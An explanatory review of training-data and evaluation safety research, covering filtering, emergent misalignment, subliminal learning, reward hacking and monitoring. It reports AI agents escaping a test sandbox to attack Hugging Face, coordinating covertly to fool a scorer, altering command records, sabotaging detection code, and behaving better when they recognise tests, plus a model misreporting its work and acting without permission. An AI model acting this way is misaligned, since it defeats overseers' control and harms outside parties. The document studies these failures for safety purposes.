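Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured the effect of filtering by how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one thirtieth of the filtered model's compute after document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth after token removal. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

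Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but this trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. When they randomly changed some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate for a poor classifier, but the model then needs more training to recover the useful knowledge it lost.

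Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. However, the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

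They suggest that after token removal, the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That also limits what a developer can do with the model. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so it would be hard to train them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about weapons-related biology, each based on the summary of a research paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. An AI system with a search tool could find such text itself.

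A filtered model can still use harmful text that a search tool finds. This matters less for a simple fact, which the user could read without the model's help, than for a technical paper that a beginner would need the model to explain. Models with circuit breaking resisted these questions even with the summary in the prompt, and filtering combined with circuit breaking generally gave the best protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

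A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness. It could train a model without the dangerous material and give trusted researchers access to a separate database of it. Other users would get the same model without the database.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology instead of accurate biology. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and added these versions to the last stage of training. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

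### Rewriting and tagging harmful text

For toxic or abusive text, the evidence for deletion is much weaker. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and tested several ways of using the scores to train models with 1.7 billion weights. One was to rewrite harmful pages so that they explained the harm. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The excerpt printed in the paper leaves out the town and the year, so rewriting can remove facts as well as hateful content.

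The researchers rewrote the worst pages as dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then rewrote those dialogues as articles with a moral lesson. Another approach was to keep harmful pages but insert a warning tag at many points in them. When the trained model writes an answer, a program can check how likely the tag is to come next in each possible continuation and discard the half where it is most likely.

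After pretraining, all the models went through the same kind of safety training, and nearly all of them then refused harmful requests. Differences emerged when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which can accidentally undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
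| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags also added | About 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly worse than training on all of them. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model was never trained on harmful text and so did not learn how to respond to it. The safest pages also covered fewer subjects, which could have contributed. The improvements came from adding text, so they do not show that deleting harmful text helps.

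When the researchers added the tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, so the timing seems important. It is less clear whether the safer models also refuse too many harmless requests. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from such refusals, but its results section reports none.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that toxic training text can make a finished model less toxic. They trained models with a billion weights on a filtered web dataset, adding varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text the same in every mixture and trained two models on each.

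Their explanation is geometric. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If *v*ᵢ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept *i*, its entanglement is

max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

An entanglement of 0 means that a concept is independent of every other one, and a value of 1 means that it shares a line with another. If toxicity is heavily entangled with informal speech, for example, suppressing toxicity will also damage informal speech. In a tiny artificial model, a rare concept became less entangled with more examples of it in the training data. In the larger models, probes of the activations recognised toxic text more accurately when the training data included 4chan.

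The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic with a prompt asking for respectful answers, two standard kinds of post-training, and steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table shows toxicity, scored automatically from 0 to 100, and perplexity on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan | Perplexity, clean data | Perplexity, 10% from 4chan |
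|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 17.8 | 25.3 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment, it was less toxic. Weak steering is the best evidence, because it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and harmed predictions much less. The 4chan model's very low toxicity score with strong steering is weaker evidence, because its perplexity nearly doubled.

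The 4chan model also did better against prompts designed to break its safeguards. With strong steering, 38.5% of these attacks succeeded against it, compared with 46% against the clean model. The difference is 15 attacks out of 200, which could be due to chance.

With steering, toxicity began to rise again when the share of 4chan text went above 10%, but it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best share for their own models by experiment. A filter had already removed much of the toxic text from their clean dataset. Ordinary web pages contain some abuse, so a developer who filters lightly may already have enough toxic text. The study therefore gives developers a reason not to remove all toxic text, but doesn't show that they should collect more.

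### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or turn on people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered with a list of blocked terms, which removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on data that included synthetic stories and articles about AI systems, which behaved well in one model's data and badly in the other's. These made up about 1% of the training text.

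In the test, the model was given situations such as designing a successor and had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. There were two sets of questions, and the researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in only one of them.

| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, situations in the added text | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
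| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The effect carried over to situations that the added documents did not describe, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. The effect also largely persisted after post-training. When prompted at that stage to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

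These figures are weaker evidence of how much harm stories of evil machines do. Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the harmful one half the time. The ordinary model chose it 45% of the time, which may only mean that it had no strong preference. After post-training, the model that had trained on extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away, much as Li and colleagues found with toxic text.

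Choosing an answer in a short test is also different from behaving well over a long task. The models trained on good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. But developers would not have to repeat pretraining to use this method. When the researchers added the examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout.

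### Whether to filter or to train afterwards

The two sides of this dispute have mostly tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because precise facts come from a few documents. A model trained without the correct spoke tension for a rare wheel is unlikely to work it out from other pages, but it can put together an insult from ordinary words. On this view, a developer can remove a dangerous fact by removing its sources, but can't remove rudeness that way, and the model may need to recognise rudeness in order to suppress it.

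O'Brien and colleagues present this as speculation, but it fits most of the results. Filtering reduced knowledge of weapons and medicine and made that knowledge harder to restore. The token-filtering experiment suggests that a model can even learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. In the experiments on conduct, training on only the safest pages made a model slightly easier to misuse, and including some toxic text made toxicity easier to control. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

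The results of Tice and colleagues are a partial exception, because removing text about AI reduced harmful choices, though good examples had a larger effect. The boundary is less clear in practice, since a forum post can contain both abuse and instructions for making a weapon. A very capable model might also work out dangerous methods from general science that no developer would want to remove.

Safety training after pretraining is easier to correct than filtering, because a developer can fix a mistake in a few days. A mistake in the filter stays in the model unless the developer pretrains it again or tries to remove the knowledge by unlearning. Rathi and Radford found that unlearning is easier to reverse than filtering. Safeguards added after pretraining are weak in an open model because anyone can fine-tune them away. A company that keeps its weights private can rely on them more, and can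 also block dangerous requests and answers.

A developer could therefore use separate filters for knowledge and conduct. The filter for weapons knowledge could have a low threshold and delete what it catches. The filter for abusive text could have a high threshold, and the developer could rewrite or tag most of what it catches and include plenty of examples of good conduct in the rest of the data. The developer should compare these choices after post-training, because testing only the base models would have favoured the clean data in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Neither filter would catch data that looks harmless but gives a model a harmful trait.

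## Harmful behaviour that clean data does not prevent

Training can make a model less safe even when every document in the training data passes inspection. The model may generalise from harmless-looking examples in ways nobody intended. Training may also reward the model for something other than what the developer wanted.

### Ordinary examples that undo safety training

Researchers knew by 2023 that fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary instructions could weaken its refusals. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) investigated which examples were responsible. He and colleagues used keyword searches to remove harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples at a time and gave it 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a score of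 5 counted as a successful attack.

To choose the examples, they estimated how much training on each one would also teach the model to give harmful answers. Let ℓ(*z*) be the model's loss on an example *z*, which is low when the model gives the example's answer a high probability. One small training step of size η on *z* lowers the loss on a harmful example *z*′ by about

η ∇ℓ(*z*) · ∇ℓ(*z*′)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the harmless example also helps the model learn the harmful one. The researchers scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the average gradient of ten harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests. They kept the 100 examples with the highest scores. Another method compared the model's activations instead of gradients, which took less compute.

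| Fine-tuning data | Attacks that succeeded, Alpaca | Attacks that succeeded, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole collection | 34.6% | 44.8% |

No attack succeeded before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 65.8%, and fine-tuning on the worst harmless examples in the Alpaca dataset raised it about as much.

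Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in the random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the beginning. The success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, though the content had hardly changed. They suggest that a chatbot's refusals depend heavily on its first few words. A model that has learned to open with "1." may do so when it would otherwise have apologised, and then go on to give the harmful answer. This conjecture fits the rewriting experiment, and may also help explain why school mathematics undid some of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' experiments.

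The examples chosen with Llama 2 also made other models more vulnerable to attack. After training on the set chosen by activations, 57.0% of attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% after training on random examples. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%. All these models are old now, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would respond.

A reviewer applying China's standard would have no reason to reject a list of healthy breakfasts. The gradient ranking might flag the list, but it requires the model's weights and some harmful examples for comparison. The ranking is also easy to get wrong. Without the comparison with safe answers, the Dolly examples ranked most dangerous produced a success rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for those ranked least dangerous.

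### A narrow fault that spreads

The fine-tuned models in that study mostly became more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports a stranger effect, in which the model volunteered harmful views. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't disclose. The training data contained nothing about people, politics or AI. On a selected set of open questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

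A filter for hateful or dangerous text would have passed this data, and nothing in the data resembled the behaviour that appeared after training. The data was not clean in every sense, however, because a scanner for security flaws could have flagged it.

In the control experiments, flawed code alone did not cause the effect. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The answers were the same in both versions, so the effect depended on what they implied about whoever wrote them. Giving someone flawed code suggests malice when it is done secretly rather than at their request.

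One explanation is that a pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and the quickest way to fit the flawed code is to become more like a malicious writer. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI supported this explanation by finding an internal feature that was active on text by morally dubious characters and became stronger after this kind of fine-tuning.

In a later paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined why training settles on the broad change. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well without becoming so broadly misaligned. They also found moderate to high overlap between the changes fine-tuning made to activations on the training prompts and those it made on the unrelated test questions. We would expect this overlap if learning the narrow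 task and misbehaving elsewhere used much of the same internal change. However, the schedule search covered only one task, and failing to find a harmless solution does not rule one out.

Some questions also bring out far more harmful answers than others. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which ones from the model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. If this holds for other models, a developer could use it to decide which questions to test most heavily, though wrong predictions would misdirect the testing.

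### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a trait from training data that contains nothing related to it. One model, the teacher, is instructed, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes takes on the trait, naming the cat as its favourite animal and even answering with "Purrfect!"

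In one of the original experiments, the teacher model was instructed to love owls. After training on numbers the teacher generated, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of answers, up from 12%. Training on numbers from the same model without the owl instruction did not have this effect. Harmful traits could pass in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher had been made misaligned by training on flawed code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of open questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

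A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount Δ_T. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the inputs in the training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T. If the student takes one small step of size η towards copying them, its weights move by

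Δ_S = η *J*ᵀ*J* Δ_T

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖*J*Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's other behaviours. The calculation gives only the direction, so the movement might be too small to matter. It also covers a single step in which the student trains on the teacher's full outputs, whereas in the experiments the student trained only on numbers sampled from those outputs.

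The result depends on both models having the same *J*, which in general requires the same starting weights. With different starting weights, the product could be positive or negative, so there is no reason to expect a trait to pass from teacher to student. Consistent with this, the effect mostly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used a teacher and student built from different base models. An exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights.

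Other researchers have reproduced the effect in a small Gemma model, but its cause is still in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, developers who train all the weights face less risk than the many companies that customise models with LoRA. The dispute is hard to settle for the GPT models because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in a tiny image classifier trained without LoRA, so LoRA is unlikely to be the only cause.

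No filter that reads the data can reliably prevent this, because the meaning of the numbers is irrelevant. Tracking where the data came from is more useful. Developers often have one model write training data for another from the same family, which is the risky case. If they record which model wrote each item, they can remove everything a faulty teacher produced. They can also use a teacher built from a different base model.

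### When a reward teaches cheating

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training, so there is no finished corpus to inspect beforehand. Even a reasonable task with a reasonable-looking score can teach the model to cheat.

Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Suppose the task is to write a program that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests use 2, 9, 17 and 21. A program that answers "yes" to 2 and 17 and "no" to everything else passes all four tests, although it is wrong about 3. If the scoring procedure gives one point for passing and none for failing, this program earns the same reward as a real solution.

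A simplified model of training shows how quickly the habit can spread. Let *c* be the chance that an attempt that cheats passes the tests, and *h* the chance that an honest attempt does. If each round of training favours whatever scored better, with strength η, then after *n* rounds

odds of cheating = starting odds × exp(η*n*(*c* − *h*))

The table starts with a model that cheats in 1% of its attempts, assumes that cheating always passes, and sets η to 0.5.

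| How often an honest attempt passes | Attempts that cheat after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 92% |
| Never, because the task is impossible | 99.6% |

Training on easy tasks hardly strengthens the habit of cheating, because honest work earns almost as much reward. Better grading helps on harder tasks. If the grader catches four cheats in five, cheating succeeds only 20% of the time, so the habit weakens when honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. But on an impossible task honest work earns no reward, so training still reinforces cheating unless the grader catches every cheat or deducts points for cheating. A developer can therefore accidentally encourage cheating by leaving broken tasks in the training set.

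In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat on coding tasks could make a model misbehave in other ways (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

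Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it acted as an agent. Three remedies worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated in almost every attempt. This resembles Betley and colleagues' control with the security class, because in both cases permission changes what the act implies about the model.

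The experiment made cheating more likely than usual, because the model had read about the tricks and the tasks were chosen for their weaknesses. It shows that the harm can spread from cheating to other behaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. Telling a model that it may cheat does not improve the quality of its code.

### The Hugging Face incident

A serious case followed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test, called ExploitGym, AI agents had to break into software through specified flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

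Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

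The two published accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concludes that they seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove success, so they had little need for an answer key. But they had read the paper that described the test, and they assumed that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the codes. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

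METR's account is more convincing on this point because it explains why agents that could already produce the codes kept going. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but they suggest different precautions. Hiding the answers better would address the problem OpenAI describes. If METR is right, agents may go to great lengths to defeat a check that they merely expect, so the developer also has to fix tasks that agents can't solve honestly.

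Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to take part.

OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not open. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to set the time shown on a post through an interface that did not allow this, so it gained control of the machine to change the time. OpenAI later searched its records and found that such behaviour had become more common over the course of training runs that contributed to the research model. The company adds that it sometimes wants agents to find clever shortcuts, which makes it hard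 to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI. METR also had to rely on AI systems, which it calls often unreliable, to read most of the roughly 1,300 long transcripts. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. For reinforcement learning, that would mean searching what the model wrote during training, which a developer can do only if it has kept the records. METR also sees value in ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

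### Behavioural tests, and models that recognise them

The simplest way to check a finished model is to put it in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. For example, OpenAI said it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation, which appeared in the Wall Street Journal, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

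A clean result says less. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, because

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An agent that carried out a million tasks a day could then misbehave in a thousand of them. That estimate also assumes the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which may be false if it can distinguish the two.

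Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, measured how often two OpenAI models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. After training meant to stop the models from acting covertly, the rate rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. The rate also rose during an experimental run that trained only for ability, so safety training is not the sole cause. These figures count only cases where the model wrote the thought down.

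Models' awareness of being tested seems to affect what they do. According to The Decoder, covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed remarks about testing from the models' reasoning, and less frequent when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement from the training may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

An invented example shows the size of the error this can cause. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it sees no sign of a test and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is

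0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If further training teaches it to recognise 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer would see the rate nearly halve, but users would still encounter the problem in 10% of tasks.

Making tests more realistic reduces this error, but a tester can't easily confirm that a model has been fooled. A model's behaviour also depends on the setup it runs in. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. A test under those conditions would have looked reassuring but missed what the same models did in the research environment.

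### Tests unlike the training tasks

A model may behave well only on the kinds of task used in its safety training, so the next check uses different ones. In the Anthropic study, a tester who only chatted with the model would have missed most of the remaining misbehaviour. Someone who tested Betley and colleagues' model only on code would have learned that it wrote insecure programs, but not that it said AI should enslave humans.

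It is hard to think of every relevant difference in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model built to work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. The tests had not covered what a persistent model might do over a long session with many chances to go wrong. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, but such tests are no longer unfamiliar to a model that has been trained to pass them. Developers should keep some tests out of training entirely, just as they should keep exam questions out of the corpus.

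### Looking inside the model

Internal measurements may reveal a problem that doesn't show in the model's answers. An inspector can compare activations before and after fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues did, or track a feature associated with malicious characters. A large change after training on something as narrow as code would be a reason to test more widely, even if the answers still looked normal.

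Like probes for backdoors, probes for harmful intentions can respond to something that merely accompanies the behaviour. An unusual activation is therefore a better reason to review the transcript than to conclude that the model has done wrong. OpenAI uses probes this way. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), small classifiers examine the model's activations at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and available reasoning.

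### Monitoring in use

Monitoring also continues after the other checks have ended, so it can catch a failure that no tester imagined. OpenAI aims for its system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a problem. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

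OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the company tested the system on an incident it already understood. In a similar test, the monitor for OpenAI's long-running model caught considerably more misconduct than before. OpenAI judged every action the monitor missed to be of low severity, but the test used only a small set of known cases.

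Alarms also help only if somebody acts on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool flagged unusual activity by agents in the same kind of test. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop.

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, depends on that reasoning being candid. In the July incident, agents wrote openly about fooling the scorer. If developers reward models for how their reasoning looks, a model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI discovered that graders in some of its reinforcement learning had accidentally been given access to the reasoning. It concluded that this had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly supports this conclusion.

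Agents may also tamper with the record of their actions. METR found small-scale cases of an agent making one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's statement that the altered outputs appeared in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Until that is resolved, a monitor should use network and system logs that the agent can't reach as well as the agent's own transcript.

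### Safety cases before a training run

All these checks need a model to examine, but the Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed showed that a model can do damage while it is still in training or testing. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies make a safety case before they begin reinforcement learning on their most capable models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people already use safety cases.

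A safety case for training is harder to make than one for deployment, because the developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The argument has to rest on how well the environment contains the model, how quickly staff would notice trouble, and the results of smaller runs. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it held back its largest planned run while it studied the behaviour of models from smaller runs. But smaller runs may not reveal behaviour that appears only in a more capable model.

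The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises OpenAI's proposed principles for safe frontier AI training in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading other models.

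The last point matters most for data safety, because it offers some protection against subliminal learning. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the team could find and remove everything it wrote, even text that looks harmless. The automatic pause is a sensible rule, but it would not have stopped the activity in June, because staff responded to that alert and chose to let the test continue. A veto might also go unused, because the people who hold it work for a company that loses time and money whenever they use it. The proposal, as IT之家 describes it, does not give a veto to anyone outside the company.

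Mowshowitz doubted whether the plan would be enough, but he welcomed it and thought that a full and genuine version would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it stood.

By November, OpenAI had put part of it into practice. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases, requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. It now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the environment. These are the company's own statements about its procedures, and a reader can't judge a safety case without seeing the argument and the evidence.

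OpenAI's leaders have since suggested extending the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want every company to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of ability. For the first such level, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do, which OpenAI says becomes harder as the models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

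The limit would measure ability mainly by perplexity, along with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without its perplexity falling far enough to reach the limit. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its models to encourage a common measure, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

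## Repairing the data and repairing the model

When a check finds a fault, the developer has to repair the data and the model separately. Deleting a page from the corpus doesn't change models already trained on it, and if the developer repairs only the model, the next model will train on the same page.

### The clean-up of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.8 billion image addresses with captions. Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He found 3,226 suspected images, according to 404 Media, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. By then, developers had trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on the dataset, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

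LAION, the non-profit that publishes the list, withdrew it at once. Eight months later it produced a cleaned version, as LAION (2024) describes. Child protection groups in Britain and Canada supplied more than 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION compared these with hashes of the images on its list, which it had computed in 2023 as a precaution against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers could replace the images. It could therefore find the links to abuse images without anyone having to look at them.

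LAION removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead. That is about one entry in 2.6 million, so a random sample of 4,000 would have had only a 0.15% chance of including one. Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already reported, so LAION also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier and a keyword search had both flagged. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the entries that LAION removed. The comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because tens of millions of harmless ones were removed too.

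Cleaning the data did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway removed one of these, an older version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

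### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In 2019, it told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data collected without proper consent. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe a similar order against Everalbum, which had to delete face-recognition technology it had improved with improperly obtained photos. Mintz (2024) reports that the FTC's proposed settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid covered "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from customers' images.

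These orders destroy all the weights, so nobody has to find one person's data in them, but everything the model learned from lawful data is lost too. A company can replace a small face-recognition model fairly easily, but the same order against a large language model would discard months of training over what might be a tiny share of the corpus. The FTC may be becoming less willing to use the remedy. Law360 quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that these deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he did not rule them out.

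### What successful unlearning would mean

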